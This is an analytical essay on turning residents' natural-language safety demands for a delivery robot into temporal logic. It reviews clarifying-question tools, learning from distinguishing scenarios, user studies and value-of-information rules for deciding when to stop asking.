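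The formula misrepresents both of the user's answers. The user had said that the window starts when the crowding first exceeds 0.2, but each half of the formula counts from the start of the trip, so G[0,30] covers the first 30 seconds, whenever the crowd appears. The formula also changes "decrease 0.5" to "below 0.5".

Suppose the pavement is empty until second 100, when the robot, travelling at 1.2 metres per second, meets a crowd and slows steadily to 0.7 over the next 30 seconds. That is what the user asked for, but it violates the formula because the robot was going faster than 0.5 at the start of its trip. Another robot could satisfy the formula and still drive through the crowd at 1.2 without slowing down, if it first travelled along the empty pavement at 0.4 for half a minute.

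Moving the window inside the outer operator fixes part of the problem:

> G[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5))

The 30 seconds now start at every moment when the crowding exceeds 0.2, and limiting the rule to the first such moment requires another condition. The drop in speed is harder to express. As the paper defines the logic, a basic condition can only test the signals' values at a single moment, so it can't compare the robot's speed now with its speed 30 seconds ago. An engineer would have to add a new signal that records the change.

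The wording of the question is part of the problem. "What specific value should signal x2 decrease?" could mean how far the speed should fall or what level it should fall to, and "0.5" could answer either. The rewritten sentence, "will decrease 0.5", is no clearer. The only question about ambiguity concerned the time window.

The program translates the candidate formulas back into English, but in the example the final one is not translated. The translation would have read roughly, "If it gets crowded at any time between seconds 10 and 150, the robot's speed stays below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the trip." Most users would have noticed that something was wrong.

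Experts can miss such errors too. An earlier example in the paper says an engine's speed should "remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". But the formula requires only that the speed be below 2,700 rpm at some moment between one and four seconds later, so a brief dip would satisfy it.

### Who notices the defects

The researchers compared their detectors with five general-purpose language models and three computer science students who had basic training in the logic. The table shows the share of requirements each classified correctly on the researchers' own test set.

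| | Missing or vague information | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1% | 54.4% |
| Three trained students | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| Specialised detectors | 91.1% | 93.1% |

If half of the sentences in the ambiguity test were ambiguous, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the general models had almost no ability to spot ambiguity. The students did much better but still misjudged more than a quarter of the sentences.

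The detectors had an advantage because their training and test sentences came from the same process. GPT-4o took clear requirements and made them ambiguous, for example by deleting a time limit or replacing a signal's name with "it". Two people experienced in the logic then checked the ambiguous versions. A detector trained on thousands of these sentences may partly learn to recognize GPT-4o's edits.

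The ambiguity detector did about as well on defective requirements found in two existing datasets, scoring 92.5 per cent on DeepSTL and 91.2 per cent on STL-DivEn. But DeepSTL's sentences came from templates, and language models wrote most of those in STL-DivEn. Nobody has shown that the detectors would do as well on the minutes of a residents' meeting.

Unnecessary questions seem to be rare, at least at the stage that writes the questions about ambiguity. When the researchers gave this stage 50 clear requirements, it asked none with GPT-4o and at most two with any other model.

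### Whether asking improves the formula

To see whether questions helped, the researchers had the same five general models translate requirements directly and then again after asking questions. Before the second translation, they used a single prompt to instruct each model to find defects in the requirements and write questions about them. KGST is the best earlier translator in the comparison.

| Formula accuracy | DeepSTL, no questions | DeepSTL, questions | STL-DivEn, no questions | STL-DivEn, questions |
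|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 38.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| KGST | 52.8% | – | 57.2% | – |
| *ClarifySTL* | – | 67.1% | – | 70.7% |

Asking questions raised the accuracy of all five models on DeepSTL and lowered it for all five on STL-DivEn. The paper concludes that interactive methods do better than direct translation, but for these models that is true only on DeepSTL. A likely reason for the losses on STL-DivEn is that the models asked about the wrong things. In a separate test with a plain prompt, fewer than half of each model's questions about ambiguity addressed the right part of the sentence.

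The full program beat KGST by 14.3 points on DeepSTL and 13.5 on STL-DivEn, though the abstract gives slightly smaller gains of 13.92 and 12.57. Much of this advantage seems to come from finding the right defects and asking good questions about them. When the researchers replaced both the detector and the question-writer of one stage with plain prompts, accuracy on DeepSTL fell to about 54 or 55 per cent, barely better than KGST.

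The 67 per cent accuracy measures how many of the symbols, words and numbers in each formula match the reference formula, position by position, not how many formulas were right. Suppose the reference is G[0,30] (speed < 0.5) and a model writes F instead of G. The robot then has to slow down only for an instant, but ten of the 11 items match, so the formula scores 91 per cent. The formula ¬F[0,30] (speed ≥ 0.5) means the same as the reference but scores close to zero, because the extra symbol at the front shifts everything else along.

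For a second, more informative measure, the researchers generated traces and checked whether each formula and its reference agreed on them. The program's formulas agreed with their references on 82.7 per cent of the traces for DeepSTL and 84.9 per cent for STL-DivEn, against 70.3 and 73.6 for KGST. This is a clear improvement, but disagreement on about one trace in six is still a lot for a safety rule. On this measure too, asking questions improved the five general models' results on DeepSTL and worsened them on STL-DivEn.

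The results look best when people judged them. For requirements with defects, they rated 91.5 to 98.4 per cent of the final formulas correct, depending on the dataset and the defect. The ten people who answered the program's questions were graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of the logic. They hadn't written the requirements and had no safety demand of their own at stake. People with that experience know that a time window needs a starting point, but a resident who has never thought about it may find the question puzzling or answer a different one. The research team says it wants to test people with more varied backgrounds.

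### Correcting the formula directly

An earlier program, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), gives users more control but requires them to read logical formulas. A language model splits its translation into fragments and shows which words each fragment came from. The user can correct, delete or add fragments, and the model then translates the whole sentence again with the corrections in its prompt.

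One of their test sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Let a mean that someone has pressed the stop button and b that the robot is stationary, and let X mean "at the next step". The expert who wrote the sentence and the program disagreed about it:

> Expert: G (a → (b ∨ X b))
>
> Program: G (a → X X b)

The expert meant that the robot must be stationary either now or one step later. The program's formula requires it to be stationary exactly two steps later and doesn't restrict it before then. Changing one fragment to b ∨ X b fixed the translation. Many people would probably take the sentence to mean that the robot must be stationary at both of the next two steps, which neither formula requires.

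Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard, at least nine of them ambiguous. The program initially translated 16 as the experts had intended, and 31 after up to three rounds of corrections. Its language model dates from 2022, so the starting figure is only of historical interest. The gain also doesn't show what ordinary users could do, since Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves.

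Seeing the formula helps users who can read the logic. In the crowd example, such a user would have seen that the window was in the wrong place. Most residents can't read the logic and would need an engineer to correct the formula for them.

### Translators that do not ask

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that most systems that translate natural language into temporal logic now use language models, with techniques such as example prompts, checking loops and extra training. Some of these systems never ask the user any questions.

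Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model identified 98.5 per cent of the basic facts that the formulas needed but combined them correctly in only 49 cases. Their own translator uses a model to break each sentence into a tree and fixed rules to build the formula from it. It translated 88.4 per cent of aerospace requirements correctly. An engineer can optionally inspect a diagram of the tree.

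One of GPT-4o's errors shows why such scores need care. A navigation system has to average the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. In simplified notation:

> Reference: G (TwoModules → (Average U (OneModule ∨ GPS)))
>
> GPT-4o: G ((TwoModules ∧ ¬OneModule ∧ ¬GPS) → Average)

Ma and colleagues call GPT-4o's formula a "silent failure", meaning well-formed but wrong. But the U ("until") operator in their reference formula means that one of those two changes must happen eventually, which the sentence doesn't require. GPT-4o's formula treats "unless" as "if not", which is at least arguable. Whoever wrote the requirement could have quickly clarified which reading was intended.

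Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, a single attempt was correct between 63 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17 per cent of attempts at it succeeded. The mistake is easier to see in a simpler rule, that robots may use the towpath except during floods:

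> Wrong: G (¬Flood → MayUse)
>
> Right: G (MayUse → ¬Flood)

The wrong formula permits robots to use the towpath in dry weather but forbids nothing, so it still holds if a robot is also permitted to use a flooded towpath. Each formula came with a short explanation for people who can't read logic. An explanation like "robots may use the towpath when there is no flood" would probably reassure them, because it sounds like the original rule. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the formulas but did not test the explanations on non-experts.

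They also accepted any formula that fitted a requirement's meaning, which is a fair way to score the models. But a 97 per cent success rate on a requirement they had labelled ambiguous shows only that the models' formulas nearly always matched an acceptable reading, which may not have been the one the writer intended.

### Badly put questions

A program that asks can also do harm, depending on what it asks. In Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, the evidence comes from 89 people using a search engine that showed them questions of different quality. Someone planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington State might get one of these:

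| Quality | Question |
|---|---|
| Low | What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York? |
| Middling | Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska? |
| High | Which Bellevue are you interested in? (with five options) |

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that poor questions made people search less successfully and left them less satisfied, although a good question afterwards partly made up for this. Even questions of middling quality did harm. Showing only good questions worked better than always showing a question, and took people less time. It may therefore sometimes be better not to ask, which is consistent with the general models' results on STL-DivEn.

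*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that in product search, a few questions accounted for most of the wrong answers, and people made fewer mistakes when they took more time. An engineer who gets odd answers from several residents should therefore check the question before doubting the residents. Asking more questions also raises the chance of an error. A resident who gets one question in ten wrong has a 34 per cent chance of giving at least one wrong answer to four questions.

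A clear question can still push people towards an answer. *SparkMe* (2026) describes leading questions as those that introduce new content, build in an assumption or hint at which answer is better. "How far should the robot stay from careless cyclists?" assumes that the cyclists are the problem. The question about the missing value in the crowd example also assumes something, that the user has a number in mind. A resident who only wants the robot to slow down noticeably may say 0.5 because the question calls for a number. Her guess then goes into the formula as if it were a considered limit. The program lets users reply that nothing is missing, but its question doesn't indicate that they can.

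Blatantly leading questions may be rare among AI interviewers. When a language model audited questions from two interviewing systems, it gave the lowest grade to two questions from one system and three from the other. It graded subtle cases more leniently, accepting a question about "challenges or benefits" that it had flagged for mild guidance.

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) lists mistakes that earlier research identified in requirements engineers' interviews. Interviewers ask questions that are too long, too vague or too technical, use jargon, or ask people for solutions instead of what they need. Almost anyone would understand "Should it slow down as soon as it meets the crowd?", but "When does the temporal window start?" contains jargon. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* tells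 its model not to ask about technical implementation, which guards against some of these mistakes.

Shen and colleagues then used transcripts of interviews about how people choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Raters judged follow-up questions for relevance, clarity and how much they would encourage an informative reply. GPT-4o's questions were no worse than those of trained interviewers, and raters preferred them when the prompt named the mistakes to avoid. The raters only read the questions, so the results don't show what people would have answered, but naming the mistakes in a prompt takes almost no effort.

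Some questions are well phrased, but the person can't answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as a model asked more questions in programming tasks, a smaller share were answerable, and success levelled off. A resident can say whether the robot should slow down in a crowd, but probably not how often its sensors should measure crowding.

### People check less after answering

Even a good clarifying question can have an unwelcome side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or booking a dinner. An assistant recommended a plan, and for half of the participants it first asked two clarifying questions. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would then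 recommend a lock that they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood by the assistant and saw less need to double-check. They were least careful about the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of the plans with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was elsewhere, and they pointed out the fault less often (23 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent).

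The plans followed participants' answers, so it isn't clear whether being asked questions made participants less careful or whether the plans looked tailored to them. The decisions were also imaginary, so residents might check more carefully when their own street is at stake. But checking was easier for participants, who could find every fault by comparing the plan with a list of requirements on the same screen, while a resident who gets a formula back has nothing she can compare.

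In the crowd example, the formula was wrong on exactly the two points the program had asked about, which are the points a user is least likely to check. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run extra checks on them. It could translate the final formula back into English and compare it with each answer. It could also keep whichever candidate formula matches the user's answer, if there is one, instead of rewriting the sentence and translating it again. Or it could describe the robot that crawls along an empty pavement and then drives through a crowd at full speed, and ask the resident whether that is what she wanted.

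## Questions about concrete scenarios

A resident doesn't need to know formal logic to object to a robot that crawls along an empty pavement and then drives through a crowd at full speed. An engineer can also use scenarios like this to find out which of two formulas she meant. The engineer looks for a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids, describes it in plain words, and asks her whether it is acceptable. Such a trace is called a distinguishing scenario.

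The story of the crash in the cycle lane, in which the robot stops right in front of a cyclist, distinguishes the contact formula from the escape formula. If the resident says the robot shouldn't have stopped there, the engineer can discard the contact formula. If she says it did nothing wrong, he can discard the escape formula.

The question should be about what the robot did. If the engineer only asks whether the story is acceptable, the resident may say no because someone got hurt, even if she thinks the robot had no better option.

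### Why not show people the formula?

Even trained people often get temporal logic wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students who had taken lectures on it and researchers who already knew it. Two groups of students got 47 per cent wrong when translating English sentences into formulas, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. The students and researchers did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23 and 24 per cent for the two student groups and 15 per cent for the researchers.

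One of the sentences said that a red light is on in exactly one state. For the delivery robot, this could be a rule that it crosses the road exactly once. Several students and researchers made a mistake that would give this formula, in which X means "at the next step":

> F (Crossing ∧ X G ¬Crossing)

The requirement is that the robot crosses at some point and never crosses again after that. A robot that crosses five times satisfies it, because the robot never crosses again after the fifth crossing. Anyone who wanted only one crossing would reject a story in which the robot crosses in the morning and again in the afternoon.

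Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found that translating formulas into indented English made no significant difference to how accurately people assessed them. The 62 participants, most with little or no knowledge of formal methods, read specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. They judged whether each one guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They tended to say that a specification guaranteed a win, so they were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss.

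That task was hard because a specification covers every possible trace. To check a specification, a reader has to think of the traces that satisfy it, including strange ones that nobody would want. A resident who hears a story considers only one trace, which a program has already found, and can compare it directly with what she wants.

### Narrowing down the candidates

According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the two main ways to obtain a formula are to have somebody write it, directly or in a more user-friendly form, and to learn it from examples of good and bad behaviour. But Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) note in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* that users get confused when asked to show how not to do a task.

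In the method that Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, propose, the program supplies the examples and the user only judges them. It works like this:

1. The user labels a few initial traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size and keeps those that fit the labels. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
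3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree.
4. If it finds one, the user labels it. Either answer contradicts one of the two formulas. The program deletes that formula and any others that don't fit the answer.
5. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
6. It stops when it can't tell any remaining rival apart from the hypothesis.

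Their example is a service robot whose user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The table shows a version small enough to work through by hand, with four candidate formulas and a robot that does one thing at a time.

| Candidate | Robot stays in its depot all day | Picks up a parcel, picks up another, makes one delivery | Picks up a parcel, waits at a red light, delivers it |
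|---|---|---|---|
| F Deliver | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| G (Pickup → F Deliver) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| G (Pickup → X Deliver) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| G (Pickup → X (¬Pickup U Deliver)) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **User's answer** | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The first answer eliminates F Deliver, which requires at least one delivery even on a day without orders. The second eliminates the formula that lets a single delivery count for both pickups. The third eliminates the formula that requires a delivery at the next step, leaving only the user's formula.

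To find such traces, the program can use formula progression, which rewrites both formulas after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, after one pickup, the second candidate still requires a delivery at some point, while the fourth requires a delivery before any other pickup. Another pickup permanently violates the fourth formula, but a delivery after that satisfies the second. The program tries shorter traces first, so the resulting story is as short as possible.

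Roy and Huang's own run had many more candidates and took 16 labels, including two at the start.

### How many questions are enough?

Each question in steps 3 and 4 eliminates at least one reading, and correct answers never eliminate the right one. So with N readings, N − 1 questions are always enough, however badly the program chooses its stories. Formulas with the same meaning count as one reading here.

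The program needed three questions to narrow down the four candidates above, which is the maximum. If it had started with the story about two parcels, it would have eliminated two candidates at once and needed only one more question. For a million readings, the maximum is 999,999 questions, which is too many to be useful, but 20 would be enough if every story halved the list, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million.

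Roy and Huang's second guarantee comes from testing the final formula on random traces. Suppose the formula gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of all traces. The chance that P independent random tests all agree with it is then at most

> (1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP)

If we want this chance to be no more than δ, we can set e^(−εP) = δ and solve for ε:

> ε = ln(1/δ) / P

With 60 tests and δ = 0.05, this gives ln(20)/60, or about 5 per cent. A formula that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of traces would pass all 60 tests at most one time in 20.

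An error rate of 5 per cent is high for a safety rule. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, somebody would have to judge about 30,000 stories. The guarantee also applies only to traces drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests are ordinary trips, they will rarely include a robot that brakes right in front of a cyclist, so the contact formula could easily pass all 60.

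Roy and Huang's results show the same weakness. A faster version of their program, which compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, ended with the wrong formula 135 times in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. Sixty random tests exposed three of these errors, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on an estimated 0.2 per cent of traces or fewer. Random tests are therefore a poor substitute for searching for traces on which two formulas disagree.

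### Differences that can never matter

Some readings differ only in situations that cannot occur. In the taxi environment, one formula requires the taxi to deliver the passenger, and another requires it to pick the passenger up and then deliver them. The formulas differ only on traces where the passenger is delivered without having been in the taxi, and no such trace is possible. The verifier will therefore reach the same verdict with either formula on every system in that world model, so there is no reason to ask the user about the difference.

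The program avoids many pointless questions by dropping rival hypotheses that it cannot distinguish from its own on any possible trace. In the simulated environments, it dropped around 300 of these per run.

However, "impossible" here means impossible according to the world model. For example, the rule against crossing the solid line might or might not have an exception for a cyclist who falls in front of the robot. If cyclists never fall in the world model, both versions of the rule allow the same traces, so the program never asks the resident about a fallen cyclist.

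### A respondent who never makes mistakes

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments. When it compared its hypothesis with every remaining rival, it found the target, or a formula equivalent to it in that setting, in every run. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when traces could be any sequence of events and 2.5 more in the simulated environments. The list sometimes contained as many as 5.1 million formulas. The faster version did worse, and its success rate depended heavily on which rivals it compared first.

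These figures show that the search works, but a simulated user answered the questions. It looked up each answer in the target formula, so every question got a correct answer. The target was also always among the candidates, because Roy and Huang set the size limit just above the target's size. They leave tests with human users and wrong answers to future work.

One wrong answer can make the program choose the wrong formula. If the resident in the table misreads the third story and calls the wait at the red light unacceptable, the program deletes the formula she meant and keeps G (Pickup → X Deliver). A robot that stops at a red light with a parcel on board violates this rule, but a robot that never leaves its depot satisfies it. The program can't detect the mistake because one candidate still fits all her answers.

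Such errors are likely in longer sessions. Even if only 5 per cent of a resident's answers are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers is 56 per cent.

An engineer could make the method more tolerant of wrong answers by lowering a formula's probability after an unfavourable answer instead of deleting the formula. Suppose two formulas are equally likely and 5 per cent of answers are wrong. After one answer, the disfavoured formula has a probability of 5 per cent. A second, independent answer that agrees with the first lowers this to about 0.3 per cent. The second question should use a different story, since someone who misread a story once may well misread it again.

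Correct answers can also lead to the wrong formula if the right one is not on the list. Suppose the resident rejected the story about two parcels because she assumed that one of them was still on board. She only wants every parcel to arrive and wouldn't mind if the robot carried two at a time. The formula she ends up with forbids that, so the robot has to make a separate trip for each parcel. None of the four candidates expresses what she meant. If the robot can carry any number of parcels, no formula built only from Pickup and Deliver can express it, because these variables do not record which parcel is which.

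One more story, in which the robot picks up two parcels and then delivers both, would have exposed the problem. The resident would accept this story, but the last remaining formula forbids it. Removing that formula would leave the list empty, and the engineer would at least know that something was missing.

### Asking for the reason

The engineer could also have asked why she rejected the story. Roy and Huang's program can do this in two steps. It first asks about the type of problem, for instance whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order. If the user says yes, it asks for details. In their example, the user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup, which becomes the hint

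> G (Pickup → F Deliver)

The program then looks first at formulas that fit the hint. The run took 16 labels with the hint and 20 without it. Across the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent, and hints that named only the type of problem produced the largest reduction. The simulated user supplied all the hints, and the detailed ones were already formulas, so the experiments did not test whether a program can translate a person's reply correctly.

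After an incorrect hint, the slower, thorough version of the program still finds the target every time if hints only change the order in which it compares rivals. If hints restrict which formulas it considers, its success rate falls to between 54 and 74 per cent. A resident's offhand remark should therefore affect which story comes next but not rule anything out.

The program can only turn a reason such as "one of the parcels never arrived" into a formula about Pickup and Deliver, but an engineer who reads it might realise that the world model needs a variable for each parcel.

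### Starting from a demonstration

Gavran and colleagues need fewer questions because the user also describes the task and demonstrates it once. In their example, a user tells a simulated robot to take one red item from a certain square, then steers it there and picks up a red item. Their program, LtlTalk, generates several formulas that fit the demonstration, giving preference to those that match the words:

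- pick up one red item there
- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile first, then pick up every red item there

The program then shows the user two scenes. In the first, the robot picks up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which rules out "any colour". In the second, the robot takes one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts this, which leaves only the first formula. The program keeps the scenes short and the surroundings simple so that the user can judge them easily.

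It gets its unacceptable examples from the demonstration by assuming that the user did no more than necessary. The user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough, so every shortened version of the demonstration counts as a failure.

Gavran and colleagues ran the program five times on each of ten tasks. It asked 2.4 questions on average and found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs. Before any questions, this formula was at the top of the list in only 15 runs. It was among the first five candidates in 38 runs, so the misses seem to come from the list and not from the questions. All ten runs on two of the tasks failed because the correct formula was longer than the program's limit, but the program still asked its questions as usual.

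Raising the limit solved one of these tasks but not the other, in which the robot had to get one item from each of two places. The program inferred that the robot had to visit the places in a particular order, because one demonstration cannot show that the order doesn't matter.

LtlTalk handles only tasks that the robot can finish, such as fetching something. The residents' demands are mostly about what must never happen, and no single demonstration can complete a rule like that. Cutting a demonstration short to generate an unacceptable example would also fail, because a shortened safe trip is usually still safe.

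### How lay people respond to example cases

The best evidence about real people comes from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people, most of them through an online platform, for tasks about which news articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some described their views in writing. Others spent five minutes responding to GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge. All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from their descriptions or answers.

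In most comparisons, GPT-4 predicted participants' judgements of new cases better after asking them questions than after reading a description they had written. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. Answering questions also did not seem to change their views, since they judged the new cases similarly to people who had only written a description.

The email task is the closest to writing a specification. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. Only questions about borderline cases clearly improved its predictions. But only about 20 people used each method, so this is weak evidence that cases work better than other questions.

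People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their own reading interests at 5.3 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A resident who is sure her one-sentence rule covers everything may likewise change her mind after hearing a few stories.

Li and colleagues' method has no list of candidate formulas. GPT-4 generates cases that seem informative, so nothing ensures that an answer will separate two readings. The result is also a prediction rather than a formula that a verifier could use. But participants could answer in their own words, which let them draw distinctions that a yes or no would have lost. When asked about stealing from a large corporation, one replied that it would be fine if done to feed a family but not to get back at the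 company.

They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. The simulated results resembled the human ones for articles and email addresses, but not for stealing bread. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, go further and have a language model label the examples their program learns a task from. This saves people's time, but a question about whom a robot may endanger is more like the one about stealing bread than the one about email addresses, so a town should ask the residents themselves about its scenarios.

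## When to stop asking and how to share questions among many people

A program that compares formulas can keep finding new scenarios long after a resident has lost patience. Roy and Huang's method stops only when it can't distinguish any remaining rival formula from its hypothesis, even if the last few differences hardly matter to anyone. But every question adds to respondent burden, the time, effort and fatigue involved in answering. An engineer should therefore stop asking when another answer would be worth less than the trouble of getting it.

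### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected loss that it removes:

> Value = L(now) − Σ P(answer) × L(after that answer)

L is the expected loss of the best choice available at that point, and the sum runs over the possible answers. A machine should ask a question only while its value exceeds the burden of asking it.

Suppose the resident demands that the robot must stop for pedestrians and cyclists on the crossing. The engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the resident meant only people on the crossing, and a 20 per cent chance that he meant every pedestrian. The penalty is 100 points for choosing the wrong formula and 5 for asking a question, and the resident's answers are right 95 per cent of the time.

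If she doesn't ask, she picks the likelier reading and expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. If she asks, there are four possibilities:

| | He answers "on the crossing" | He answers "every pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| He meant on the crossing | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| He meant every pedestrian | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

If she follows his answer, she chooses wrongly with probability 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so her expected loss falls to 5. His answer lowers her expected loss by 15 points and asking adds 5, so she should ask.

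Whether to ask again depends on what he says:

> After "on the crossing": 100 × 0.01 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3
>
> After "every pedestrian": 100 × 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17.4

In the first case, where the answer was expected, she should stop, because even a perfect second answer could save only 1.3 points. In the second case, where the answer was unexpected, it is worth asking again, because another independent answer would cut the expected loss from 17.4 to 5. If he now says "on the crossing", the two answers cancel out, leaving her as uncertain as she was before asking, and a third question is worth 15 points.

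### Catastrophic mistakes and unknown costs

Now suppose that choosing either formula wrongly loses 10,000 points. After he answers "on the crossing", the remaining expected loss is 130 points instead of 1.3, and stopping looks reckless. But one more answer can't help, because even if he said "every pedestrian", the two answers would cancel out and she would still pick the reading with an 80 per cent chance. Only two contrary answers in a row would change her choice. Allowing up to two more questions cuts the expected loss from 130 points to 37, and asking them uses up at most 10 points. A program that looks only one question ahead would assign the next question a value of zero and stop, so for high stakes it should evaluate short series of questions.

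Often one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for driving past a pedestrian whom the resident wanted to protect, and 10 for stopping unnecessarily. The engineer should choose the strict formula, which covers every pedestrian and has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Even after the answer "on the crossing", the strict formula has an expected loss of just under 10, compared with 130 for the lenient one. Since one answer wouldn't change her choice, she should prove the strict formula without asking, despite the high stakes. High stakes justify more questions when neither formula is a safe default, as with "The robot may not stop at the crossing", where enforcing the stronger reading would get people hurt.

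She may not know how many points to deduct for a mistake. In the first example, the question lowers the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points, so it is worth asking if a mistake is more than 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 times as bad as the question. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a broken leg is than a question, but it is surely more than seven times as bad.

If she doesn't know the probabilities either, she can use minimax regret. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning problems. The value of a missing fact is the worst loss that the safest plan could still suffer without it. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a bridge is open. The bridge route takes 20 minutes but is impossible if the bridge is closed, which counts as a loss of 1. The road takes 24 minutes either way, so taking it loses 4/20 = 0.2 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is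 closed. The road is therefore the safest plan, and the missing fact has a value of 0.2. If the road also took 20 minutes, the value would be zero and there would be no reason to ask.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has an agent ask a question only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve what it does next. The second condition rules out some questions whose answers matter a great deal to the user. In one of the paper's tasks, a sweet-maker's true price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about the price would reduce the agent's uncertainty without improving its plan.

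The formula for a question's value is simple, but language models can struggle to work out which questions are worth asking. Tang, Fan and colleagues tested four models on 43 tasks in which a simulated person held facts missing from the records. Many of the important facts had a lookalike that made no difference to the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the important facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the lookalikes. This small preference disappeared on the larger tasks. The four models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had all the facts.

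### Programs that decide when to ask

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) used a related calculation to rank questions. They trained a neural network on 61,678 posts from technical help forums, each with a clarifying question and its answer. For a new post, the program collected ten questions that people had asked about similar posts. It scored each question by how useful the post would become with each possible answer added, weighted by how likely that answer was. Asking someone who needs help with Ubuntu which version they have, for instance, is a good question because they can easily answer it and the answer will probably be useful.

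Ten experts, working in pairs, judged the questions for 500 posts. At least one of the two experts considered the program's first choice the best question in 27.7 per cent of cases, compared with 17.5 per cent when the questions were ordered at random. The experts rarely agreed on a single best question. The method doesn't account for the burden of answering a question, so it can choose which one to ask but can't decide whether asking is worthwhile.

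In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates how likely each possible goal is, simulates answers to several questions, and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it. It stops when no question is worth the penalty. In one test, correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a patient earned 10. In an example with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the model stopped after eight questions about the animal but asked 13 about the patient. If it had stopped at 90 per cent confidence instead, it would have asked 17 questions about the animal, and nine about the patient before giving the wrong diagnosis.

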